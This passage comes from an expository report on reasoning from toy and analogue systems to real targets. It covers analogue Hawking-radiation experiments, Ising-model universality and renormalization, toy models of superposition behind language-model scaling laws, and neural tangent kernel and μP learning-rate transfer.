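- *E*: experimenters observe the predicted radiation in the laboratory.

In the basic example at the start of this report, a match could bear on the target only through the toy claim. Here the two systems are linked by *X*, a general statement that makes both models more likely to be right. Observing *E* raises the probability of *A*, which raises that of *X*, which raises that of *M*. The theorem says that *P*(*M* given *E*) is greater than *P*(*M*) if four conditions hold:

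- *P*(*X*) is between 0 and 1.
- *P*(*M* given *X*) is greater than *P*(*M* given not *X*).
- *P*(*A* given *X*) is greater than *P*(*A* given not *X*).
- *P*(*E* given *A*) is greater than *P*(*E* given not *A*).

The proof shows that the increase equals *P*(*X*) × *P*(not *X*) ÷ *P*(*E*), multiplied by the three differences between the probabilities in the last three conditions. If any of those differences is zero, the experiment does not change the probability of *M*.

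More experiments help, but only up to a point. With an unlimited number of different kinds of analogue system, all showing the radiation, the probability of *X* approaches 1. The probability of *M* then approaches *P*(*M* given *X*), so the total gain approaches

*P*(not *X*) × [*P*(*M* given *X*) − *P*(*M* given not *X*)].

Suppose that *P*(*M* given *X*) is 0.8 and *P*(*M* given not *X*) is 0.3. If *P*(*X*) starts at 0.5, *P*(*M*) starts at 0.55 and can rise to at most 0.80, a gain of 0.25. If *P*(*X*) starts at 0.9, *P*(*M*) starts at 0.75 and can gain at most 0.05. If *X* makes no difference to the probability of *M*, the gain is zero however many experiments succeed.

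The next table shows how quickly successes raise *P*(*X*) from a starting value of 0.5. The assumed probability of *A* is 0.9 if *X* is true and 0.4 if not, and that of *E* is 0.9 if *A* is true and 0.2 if not. Each success then has a Bayes factor of about 1.7 in favour of *X*.

| Kinds of system that show the radiation | Probability of *X* | Probability of *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
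| 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The number of kinds of system matters here, and repeating the Technion experiment thousands of times would still test only one kind. Experimenters have also tried water tanks and optical systems. *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (2010) describes a tank with turbulence and viscosity, which the ideal theory leaves out. Seeing the effect there too would be better evidence for *X* than seeing it in another clean condensate.

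Dardashti and colleagues also derived that, other things being equal, experimenters learn more about black holes from a laboratory system they understand less well. They therefore expected superfluid helium-3 to be more informative than a Bose-Einstein condensate. This resembles the case of the carefully checked theorem, where the toy claim is already almost certain, so another match changes little. In practice, other things are rarely equal, because a poorly understood system gives experimenters more ways to mistake something else for Hawking radiation.

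### Where the probabilities come from

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (June 2026), Linnemann and Wüthrich objected that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on probabilities that nobody has good grounds for choosing. To see how scientists handle such cases, they looked at gravitational-wave astronomy. When astronomers had detected only a few collisions between black holes, they used deliberately uninformative priors. Later they could base their priors on the whole population of observed collisions, and some estimates changed a lot. For one event, the estimated mass of the larger black hole fell from 45 to 38 solar masses. Astronomers treated strong dependence on the prior as a reason to collect more data.

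Nobody can do this for Hawking radiation, because there is no population of measured black holes to learn from. The crucial difference, between *P*(*M* given *X*) and *P*(*M* given not *X*), currently comes from theoretical arguments about universality. Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that if those arguments remain speculative, the resulting increase in the probability of *M* is only a reason to investigate further. They add that if physicists instead had a well-tested theory of quantum gravity that implied Hawking radiation, *M* would already be almost certain, and a condensate experiment could add nothing.

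The dilemma seems too strict, because physicists could have partial evidence. But the objection to precise numbers is sound. A sceptic who thinks we can learn nothing about quantum gravity from atoms can set the difference to zero, an optimist can set it to 0.5, and no laboratory experiment on sound can show which is right. With the numbers above, analogue experiments could therefore raise the probability of *M* by anything from 0 to 0.25.

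### Magnets and boiling fluids

Physicists have tested another claim of universality directly on its target. The claim began with the *Ising model*, a simple model of magnets that Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s. It is a grid of *spins*, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they are aligned, while heat flips them at random. Below a *critical temperature*, most spins point the same way and the material is magnetic, while above it roughly equal numbers point up and down.

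A fluid has a critical point too. As a sealed container of liquid and vapour warms up, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until they become identical at the critical temperature. The Ising model can represent a fluid if an up spin means that a molecule occupies a site and a down spin means that the site is empty. Real molecules move freely and have complicated shapes, so this description of them is plainly false.

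A *critical exponent* describes how quickly some quantity changes near the critical point. The difference in density between liquid and vapour, for example, is proportional to

(1 − *T*/*T*c)^*β*,

where *T*c is the critical temperature and *β* is the exponent. Mean-field theory, which here averages over a spin's neighbours and so ignores local fluctuations, gives *β* = 1/2. Bringing the fluid ten times closer to its critical temperature would then shrink the density difference by a factor of 3.2. For the three-dimensional Ising model, *β* is about 0.326, and the factor is only 2.1. An experiment can easily tell these apart.

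| Exponent | Quantity it describes | Mean-field | 3D Ising | Measured in fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *β* | Density difference between liquid and vapour | 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.32–0.33 |
| *γ* | Compressibility | 1 | 1.237 | about 1.24 |
| *ν* | Distance over which fluctuations are correlated | 0.5 | 0.630 | about 0.63 |
| *α* | Heat capacity | 0 | 0.110 | about 0.11 |

The agreement took decades to establish. In 1945, Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, including neon, xenon and methane, and found that they fell on nearly the same curve once he divided each temperature and density by its critical value. An exponent of 1/3 fitted well, which counted against mean-field theory. But into the 1970s, many measurements of *β* in fluids were around 0.35, while estimates for the Ising model were around 0.31, so some physicists wondered whether fluids belonged with the Ising model.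 In 1976, Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover measured xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride much closer to their critical points and found exponents consistent with the Ising model. Improved calculations also raised the estimate of the model's *β*.

This was a severe test of whether the Ising model's results apply to real fluids, because the measurements were made on real fluids and mean-field theory predicted different numbers. For some years, the measurements appeared to disagree with the Ising model.

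### Why the details drop out

*Renormalization*, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's, explains the agreement. Near the critical temperature, spins form patches in which most point the same way. The typical size of the largest patches, called the *correlation length*, grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value.

1. Divide the grid into blocks two spins wide, and replace the eight spins in each block with one spin that follows the majority.
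2. Work out how strongly the new spins must influence one another to reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones.
3. Treat the new spins as an ordinary grid. Since its spacing is twice as large, the correlation length is now half as many spacings.
4. Repeat.

Away from the critical temperature, the correlation length soon shrinks to less than one grid spacing, and the grid looks either fully ordered or fully random. Exactly at the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite when halved. The interactions between spins settle into a pattern, called a *fixed point*, that further repetition doesn't change.

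Grids with different arrangements of sites and different short-range forces reach the same fixed point because most of the differences between them fade with each repetition. In the three-dimensional Ising model, the slowest of these to fade shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 each time, so about 0.3 percent of it remains after ten repetitions. This also explains why the fluid measurements improved closer to the critical point. The correlation length is larger there, so it takes more repetitions to shrink to about the grid spacing, and the differences between fluids fade further.

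A small departure from the critical temperature instead grows by a factor of about three each time. That factor depends only on the fixed point, so it is the same for every system that ends up there. It also determines the exponent *ν*. If the correlation length halves whenever the distance from the critical temperature triples, then *ν* must be log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63.

The critical temperature is the one temperature at which a system's original interactions lead to the fixed point, so every detail of those interactions can shift it. In units of the interaction strength between neighbours, it is 4.51 for an Ising model on a simple cubic grid, where each spin has six neighbours, and 6.35 on a body-centred cubic grid, where each has eight. The exponents are the same on both grids. Among real fluids, the critical temperature ranges from about 5 kelvin for helium to 290 for xenon and 647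 for water. A physicist could therefore rely on the Ising model to predict *β* for a fluid nobody has measured, but not to predict its critical temperature.

Renormalization also shows which details matter. The exponents depend on the number of dimensions (*β* is 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model), the range of the forces, and the directions in which spins can point. In iron and nickel, spins can point in any direction, and *β* is closer to 0.37. The Ising model's exponents therefore describe boiling fluids better than they describe the most familiar magnets.

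Physicists can check these properties in a fluid before they apply the model, and then measure the exponents as well. For a black hole they can do neither, which is why the word "universality" is worth much less there. (Researchers who propose universality in neural networks also lack a comparable account of which differences between networks fade.)

### A discrepancy in helium

The most precise test of universality doesn't quite match the prediction. When liquid helium becomes a *superfluid*, which flows without friction, it should have the same exponents as magnets whose spins can point in any direction within a plane. Gravity blurs this transition by making the pressure higher at the bottom of a sample, so John Lipa and colleagues flew their experiment on the space shuttle in 1992. They measured the heat capacity to within a few billionths of a kelvin of the transition. Their final analysis,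 published in 2003, gave *α* = −0.0127 ± 0.0003.

Calculations give an *α* of about −0.0152. The gap between this and the measured value is roughly eight times the experiment's stated uncertainty, although it corresponds to a difference of only about 0.1 percent in *ν* (0.6709 measured, 0.6717 calculated). Shai Chester and colleagues derived the theoretical value in 2019 from general consistency conditions on the fixed point, and it agrees with separate computer simulations of the model. Because these two methods are very different, the error is more likely to be in the experiment or in the formula used to extract *α* from its data, but nobody has found it yet.

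## The toy model of superposition and the loss of language models

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size, a regularity called a *scaling law*. Developers rely on this law when they plan larger models, but researchers disagree about what sets its exponent. One explanation was developed from a toy model built for another purpose.

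### Storing more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. They suspected superposition and built a small network to see when it occurs. The network only has to store and recover its inputs, which is simpler than computing in superposition.

Each input is a list of *n* numbers that stand for features, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a hidden layer with only *m* dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

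*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with more weight on more important features.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can give them opposite directions and store *x*₁ − *x*₂. In the second arrangement, the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). These outputs are exact if only one feature is active. If both features are active, each output is off by the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

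Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*. Ignoring one feature and always guessing its average gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, while sharing the dimension gives a loss of *p*²/3. At *p* = 0.1, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003, so sharing is far better. If both features are always active, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333, so sharing is far worse. The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7.

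Elhage and colleagues did this kind of calculation for a range of sparsities and relative importances, then trained networks at each setting. The trained networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, as the calculation predicted.

With more features, the arrangements became more complex. When the features were always active, a network with two dimensions and five features stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When 80 percent of the values were zero, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it arranged all five in a pentagon. Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions formed many small shapes, including triangles and tetrahedra. Theory offers a reason for these shapes, because minimizing interference between equally important features that are rarely active together resembles the Thomson problem of finding how charges that repel one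 another settle on a sphere. Several of the shapes are known solutions to that problem.

These results are good evidence for the claim about the toy model, because training could have got stuck in other arrangements. But they depend on several assumptions. The experimenters chose how sparse the features were and, in the main experiments, made them independent. They also assumed that a network represents each feature as a direction, and trained the toy model to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model predicts a token it has not seen.

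Elhage and colleagues tested features that did not occur independently. Features that always occurred together tended to take directions at right angles, or side by side if there was no room, and the network sometimes merged them into one. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. They described the geometry as almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. They also found it very unclear which results would generalize to real networks.

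### Controlling the degree of superposition

Three years later, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used a modified version of the toy model to explain scaling laws. In their version, some features are much more common than others, as some words are in a language. They kept the number of features fixed, at 1,000 or 10,240, and varied the width *m* of the hidden layer.

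Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Rare features contribute little to the loss, so ordinary weight decay shrinks their directions to almost nothing, and only about *m* features keep a direction. They called this *weak superposition*. Negative weight decay instead pushes the length of every direction towards 1. With it, even the rarest features kept a direction, and the network was in *strong superposition*. The researchers could therefore change the amount of superposition without changing the data, and separate the effects of the two.

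Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network does not store. It is close to 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies, where 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's value. Suppose the frequency of the feature with rank *i* is proportional to 1/*i*^*α*, with *α* greater than 1. If the network stores the *m* most common features, the sum of the remaining frequencies is proportional to 1/*m*^(*α* − 1). With *α* = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

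Under strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law for all three frequency patterns that the authors tried in their larger networks.

| How feature frequency falls with rank | Power law under weak superposition? | Exponent under strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | No | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| As a power law (*α* = 1.2) | Yes | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| In a straight line | No | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

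### Why doubling the width halves the interference

An exponent of 1 means that the loss is proportional to 1/*m*, and geometry explains why. The *overlap* between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random directions in *m* dimensions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's *m* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, because the direction is random, so each averages 1/*m*. The mean squared overlap is therefore 1/*m*, which halves from 0.001 to 0.0005 when *m* goes from 1,000 to 2,000.

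If only feature *j* is active, with value *v*, the output for feature *i* contains a false signal equal to *v* times the overlap between the two features. The loss squares this error, so the loss is on average proportional to 1/*m*. Feature frequencies affect the size of the loss but not how fast it falls with width.

Training can't improve much on random directions by this measure. For *n* directions in *m* dimensions, the mean squared overlap is never less than (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)), which is almost 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. Three features arranged in a triangle in two dimensions reach this minimum exactly, since their overlaps are all −1/2 and the minimum is 1/4. Training can still spread the overlaps more evenly, or give common features less of the interference. In the toy networks, the overlaps among the most strongly represented features were close to the minimum,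 and usually more even than random ones.

The argument leaves out the ReLU and the bias, which remove some of the interference. Liu and colleagues argued that the omission would not change the exponent, but they could not solve for the best weights, so nothing guaranteed the match with trained networks.

The exponent did change when common features were much more common than rare ones. It was close to the larger of 1 and 2(*α* − 1), so it began to rise once *α* passed 1.5. The authors explain that only about *m*²/2 directions can all have small overlaps with one another, so the remaining features crowd together and contribute a loss proportional to 1/*m*^(2(*α* − 1)). This explanation is incomplete because, if the loss is the sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly should dominate at large widths, but the fitted exponent followed the faster one. The authors present the rule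 as an observation and say they cannot predict exactly where the change occurs.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features. A language model's final matrix, its *head*, has one row for each token, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of that row and the last hidden state. The rows therefore correspond to the toy model's feature directions.

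The authors first checked whether the models were in strong superposition. They concluded that the models were, because every row had a length well above zero and there were far more tokens than dimensions. This check could hardly have failed, because more than fifty thousand rows cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, and a row of zeros would give its token the same score in every context.

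Next, they scaled each row to length 1 and averaged the squared overlaps between all pairs of rows. The averages fell roughly as 1/*m*, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. This is also weak evidence for the toy's mechanism, since random rows would give the same result. It does rule out a head whose rows mostly point in similar directions, because the average would then be much higher. But it does not show that training arranges tokens as it arranges the toy's features, and the comparison by Borobia and colleagues, in which real weight matrices did worse than random codes, suggests that it may not.

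The test of the loss was more demanding. The authors measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + constant.

They fitted one exponent *a* and one coefficient *C* for all the models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, for a total of 18 fitted numbers. The theory had predicted only the exponent, which should be close to 1. The fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes 47 percent of the width-dependent loss instead of 50 percent.

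The constants are necessary because even a perfect model can't know exactly which word comes next. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving such a constant out of a fit can make the exponent look less than half its actual size.

An exponent near 1 in language models is evidence about those models, which the toy model could not provide. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the result is under a rival theory. Suppose the rival makes every exponent from 0 to 2 equally likely. The chance of a result within 0.1 of 1 is then 10 percent. If the chance is 60 percent under the superposition theory, the Bayes factor is 6 in that theory's favor.

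Developers usually make wider models deeper as well, so a fit that includes only width will attribute to width some of the improvement that comes from depth. Liu and colleagues recognized this and suggested that the loss due to limited depth might fall at a similar rate, but they had not measured that rate.

### Separating width from depth

All three authors returned to the problem with a new colleague in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026). They fitted separate power laws for width, depth and the amount of training data to about 200 measurements from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study scaling. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, and the depth exponent was a much less certain 1.2 ± 0.3. This is better evidence for an inverse-width law than the earlier fit, because it allows for depth.

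The authors wrote that two regimes "can lead to power-law scaling", so they did not treat the depth exponent as enough to identify a mechanism. In the first regime, the layers approximate a smooth process in small steps, as a computer does when it calculates a planet's path. In the second, which they called *ensemble averaging*, many layers make similar corrections, and their independent errors partly cancel.

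Toy networks of 6 to 48 layers were trained to imitate a 128-layer network. When the 128-layer network's layers were all different, the loss fell as 1/depth, an exponent of 1, as averaging predicts. When its layers were identical, so that it carried out a smooth process, the exponent was near 3 for fully trained imitators but near 1 early in training. An exponent of 1 could therefore mean either averaging or a smooth process that the network had not finished learning.

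To separate the two explanations, the authors examined the hidden states of Pythia language models. A smooth process should change the hidden state in nearly the same direction from one layer to the next. In the language models, successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, as they did in the toy networks that averaged. The authors concluded that averaging was the more likely explanation, but accepted that another mechanism might produce the same exponent and similar hidden states. This is a stronger argument than the match between exponents alone, because the two explanations predicted different measurements.

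In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combined these results into a broader hypothesis that loss falls as one over width, one over depth, and one over the cube root of training time. The details of the data and architecture would change only the coefficients. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so the best shape for a given size has width proportional to depth. Loss should then fall as one over the cube root of the number of parameters. This exponent of 1/3 agrees well with a separate estimate of 0.35 ± 0.02 for Chinchilla.

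For most of their fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients. A good fit then shows that the exponents are compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would do worse. They also had only six Pythia models from which to estimate three numbers, one each for width, depth and the remaining loss. In another family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so fits to its models cannot separate their effects. Liu and Gore have no counterpart to renormalization yet, and they say that the boundaries of the proposed class are unknown.

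*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with the predicted proportions. The study trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. If width and depth should grow in proportion, the best depth should grow as the number of parameters to the power 1/3. The study found a power of 0.46, which over its range of sizes means that depth grows about tenfold instead of five- or sixfold. If width and depth each contribute a power law to the loss, a power of 0.46 implies that the depth exponent is only about 0.6 times the width exponent. This result casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the models were tiny and all followed one training recipe, whereas the theory is meant for large models.

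### Rival explanations of the exponent

The more common view is that the exponents of scaling laws come from power laws in the data. The toy model behaves this way under weak superposition, where the exponent is *α* − 1. If the features are tokens, whose frequencies have an *α* of about 1, the loss should hardly fall with width, but in language models it falls much faster. The relevant features might instead be skills or facts, whose frequencies nobody has measured. If their *α* were 1.91, the exponent would be the observed 0.91, so this view can fit the result, though it did not predict it.

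Other work in this tradition mostly concerns different exponents. In the simulations of *Effective Frontiers* (2026), loss falls faster with more data when rare items make up less of the total. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for dataset size from two measurable properties of language. According to Liu and Gore, this gives 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with early training but is well below the 0.28 originally reported for Chinchilla. They suggest that the data may set the exponent early in training and the fixed mechanisms later.

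Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed power laws, which counts against the idea that scaling laws must come from the data. But when they trained similar models on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily. A mechanism that is insensitive to the data should give a similar exponent each time, although the exponent need not be 1/3 when depth is fixed at two layers.

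Another rival theory predicts an inverse-width law directly. In 2024, Jinyeop Song and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the superposition theory, proposed that the parts of a wide network perform the same task with independent errors, which average out. The mean squared error is then proportional to one over the number of parts. Liu and colleagues replied that this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. That may be right, but an exponent of 1 isn't evidence for it, because both theories predict that value.

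Two experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could train language models of the same width, use weight decay to vary the amount of superposition, as in the toy model, and check whether the loss changes as the measured overlaps predict. They could also change how often different features appear in the training data. If the data determine the exponent, it should change, whereas under strong superposition it should stay near 1 until the frequencies become very uneven. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar contrast in how fast toy networks learn and finds that without superposition the exponent depends on the data.

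Models that read text one byte at a time would allow another test. They have only 256 tokens, so a head with 256 or more dimensions could give every token its own direction. If loss kept falling as one over width beyond 256 dimensions, overlap between tokens in the head could not be the reason. Averaging could still explain it, as could interference between other features inside the model.

### Tokens and the features inside a model

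That last possibility is hard to test because the toy's features have no agreed counterpart in a language model. Tokens are convenient because researchers can count them and read their directions from the head, but they don't satisfy the toy's assumption of independence. Exactly one token comes next, so each token excludes all the others, and interchangeable words, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", tend to have similar directions. Liu and colleagues allowed for some of this when they extended their argument from squared error to the loss that language models use, but that extension is also an approximation.

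The features in a model's inner layers are probably more abstract than tokens, and nobody has a complete list of them. As Shi and colleagues point out, the test covered only the head, so it does not show what makes loss fall in the rest of the network. They also cite evidence that some models do not represent certain concepts as single directions. For the features that are single directions, researchers would need to know how many there are, how often each is active and which ones occur together. The number alone affects what the toy model predicts. By the *m*²/2 estimate, fifty thousand features can all have small overlaps in about 320 dimensions, but a million would need about 1,400, which is more than some of the smaller models in the test have.

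## Infinite-width theory and the tuning of large networks

Developers of large language models often choose training settings by experimenting on much smaller models. They can use a theory of infinitely wide networks to adjust those settings for size. The theory's main prediction has held up fairly well in large models, but researchers still disagree about why. Two earlier theories, each of which closely matched the networks it was derived for, help explain the dispute.

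### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no nonlinear step between its layers, so the layers' matrices can be multiplied into a single matrix, and depth adds nothing to what the network can compute. Training is still complicated, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the others.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the learning curve of such a network with one hidden layer. They divided the task into *modes*, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern. A mode's strength *s* measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, which differ in many ways, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

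Besides linearity, the derivation assumes that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that training steps are very small. It also assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer and does not interfere with the others. For each mode, the network then has one weight *a* into the hidden layer and one weight *b* out of it, and it has learned the mode once *ab* equals *s*. Training changes *a* in proportion to *b*(*s* − *ab*), and *b* in proportion to *a*(*s* − *ab*). If the two start out equal, their product *u* obeys

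*τ* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where *τ* is one divided by the *learning rate*, the setting that controls the size of training steps. Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *u* is small. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

*u*(*t*) = *sE*/(*E* − 1 + *s*/*u*₀), with *E* = e^(2*st*/*τ*),

where *u*₀ is the starting value. Suppose that two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001.

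| Time, in units of *τ* | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network almost finishes learning the strong mode before it makes much progress on the weak one. The time it takes to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula where some of these assumptions fail, in linear networks with small random initial weights and in networks with a smooth nonlinearity. It was a reasonable approximation in both cases, with some delay in learning. They warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks was "likely to be problem dependent".

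The order of learning seems to carry over more widely than the exact learning times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. Saxe and colleagues also used their theory to find starting weights that let very deep linear networks learn about as fast as shallow ones. They showed that similar weights help training signals pass through deep nonlinear networks under certain conditions.

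### The neural tangent kernel

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) kept the nonlinear steps and instead simplified training by letting the network's width go to infinity.

The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move to change the output by a given amount. Suppose a network adds the outputs of *n* hidden neurons and divides by √*n*, which keeps its output at a moderate size when the weights are random. Changing one neuron's weight by a small amount changes the output by roughly that amount divided by √*n*. If all *n* weights change by 1/√*n* in directions that push the output the same way, the output changes by about *n* × 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move by only about 1 percent of its typical starting size for this to happen.

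When weights move so little, the output is almost a linear function of the changes in them. Training then depends on the *neural tangent kernel*, which gives, for every pair of inputs, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. With squared error, the network's error splits into components that shrink exponentially, each at its own fixed rate, without the slow start of the S-shaped curve. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments, wide networks trained on artificial data and on handwritten digits behaved much like the limit.

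Statisticians already knew much about linear models with a fixed kernel, and theorists built on this to predict test error. Simon and colleagues report that these predictions are accurate for many kinds of target function. Exact predictions are rare in this field, so the result was impressive, and it made the kernel look like a promising theory of deep learning in general.

However, the predictions were accurate for networks that behave linearly during training, and ordinary networks often do not. In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called the linear behaviour *lazy* training. Simon and colleagues reproduced one of their experiments, in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three neurons. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely moved, although its loss fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered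 around the directions that the three neurons used. With the smaller multiplier, the network was in the *feature-learning* regime, where the hidden layer adapts to the structure of the task.

### How far ordinary networks are from the kernel

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how far the kernel falls short of a real network. They trained an image classifier to tell dogs from horses and compared it with two linear models, one using the infinite-width kernel and the other using the kernel of the actual network before training. For all three models, test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images. The last column below is calculated from the exponents of these power laws.

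| Model | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Kernel of the untrained network | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The kernels therefore greatly overestimate how much data the network needs. With a small training set, a kernel and a network can have similar error rates, and which one does better may depend on the size of the set. Earlier comparisons had reached mixed conclusions. Comparing the exponents shows a difference that can be missed when the error rates are close at a single size.

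A further experiment confirmed the theorem but also showed how little it applied to ordinary networks. Vyas and colleagues had set up their networks so that the networks had to behave like the kernel at infinite width. If the kernel performs worse than a finite network, adding neurons must eventually make the network worse too. With 4,000 training images, test performance first improved with width, then deteriorated towards that of the kernel.

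The theorem applies when the network is much wider than the number of training examples, whereas nearly all practical networks have far more examples than neurons in a layer. A theorist could have tested the theory on ever wider networks, seen the match improve, and learned nothing about whether ordinary networks are lazy. (The kernel may still be useful for some large models. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave almost linearly during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a narrower task.)

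### A limit that keeps feature learning

Dividing the network's output by *n* instead of √*n* gives a different limit. If each of the *n* weights again moves by 1/√*n*, the output now changes by only 1/√*n*. For the output to change by 1, each weight must move by an amount comparable to its starting size, so the hidden layer can learn features however wide it is. The mean-field theory of modular addition likewise studies a limit in which neurons can specialize.

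In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu turned this idea into a set of rules for deep networks called *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. The rules specify how to scale starting weights and learning rates with width so that each training step changes every layer's activity by a similar amount, whatever the width.

Adam, the most common training method for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small its gradient is. Suppose a hidden neuron has 1,000 inputs, each about 1 or −1, and a step changes every weight by 0.001. If the changes all line up with the signs of the inputs, the neuron's weighted sum changes by 1. If their signs are unrelated to the inputs, most of their effects cancel, and the sum changes by only about 0.03. With 4,000 inputs, the sum changes four times as much in the aligned case and twice as much in the unrelated case.

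μP assumes that the changes are aligned, so it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by four when the width grows fourfold. The *embedding*, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers, is different. The network looks up one row for each token and does not add over the width, so the embedding's learning rate should stay the same. If a model becomes *m* times as wide, the main rules for Adam are:

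| Layer | Learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by *m* | divided by *m* |
| Output | divided by *m* | divided by *m*² |

The rules also change how a transformer scales its attention scores. Under standard practice, all layers share one learning rate, so a developer who lowers it to keep wide hidden layers stable also slows learning in the embedding layer.

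If μP makes training steps equally effective at every width, the best base learning rate should settle at a constant value as networks get wider. Developers could then find this rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which researchers call *learning-rate transfer*.

### The test on large models

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this first on small image classifiers in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). As the width rose from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten under standard scaling but stayed nearly the same under μP.

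They then tuned a model with 13 million parameters and copied the settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The whole search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with these settings, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Copying settings without μP made training fail completely.

The largest test was on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues tuned a model of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and the tuning took 7 percent as much computation as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model across a set of tests.

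Some of the improvement over the rerun may have nothing to do with the learning rate. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model used higher-precision arithmetic because training had repeatedly failed without it. Still, the settings from a tiny model worked on a very large one, as the theory had predicted. Standard scaling had failed to achieve this in the BERT test. Developers have since used variants of μP for many language models with published training recipes.

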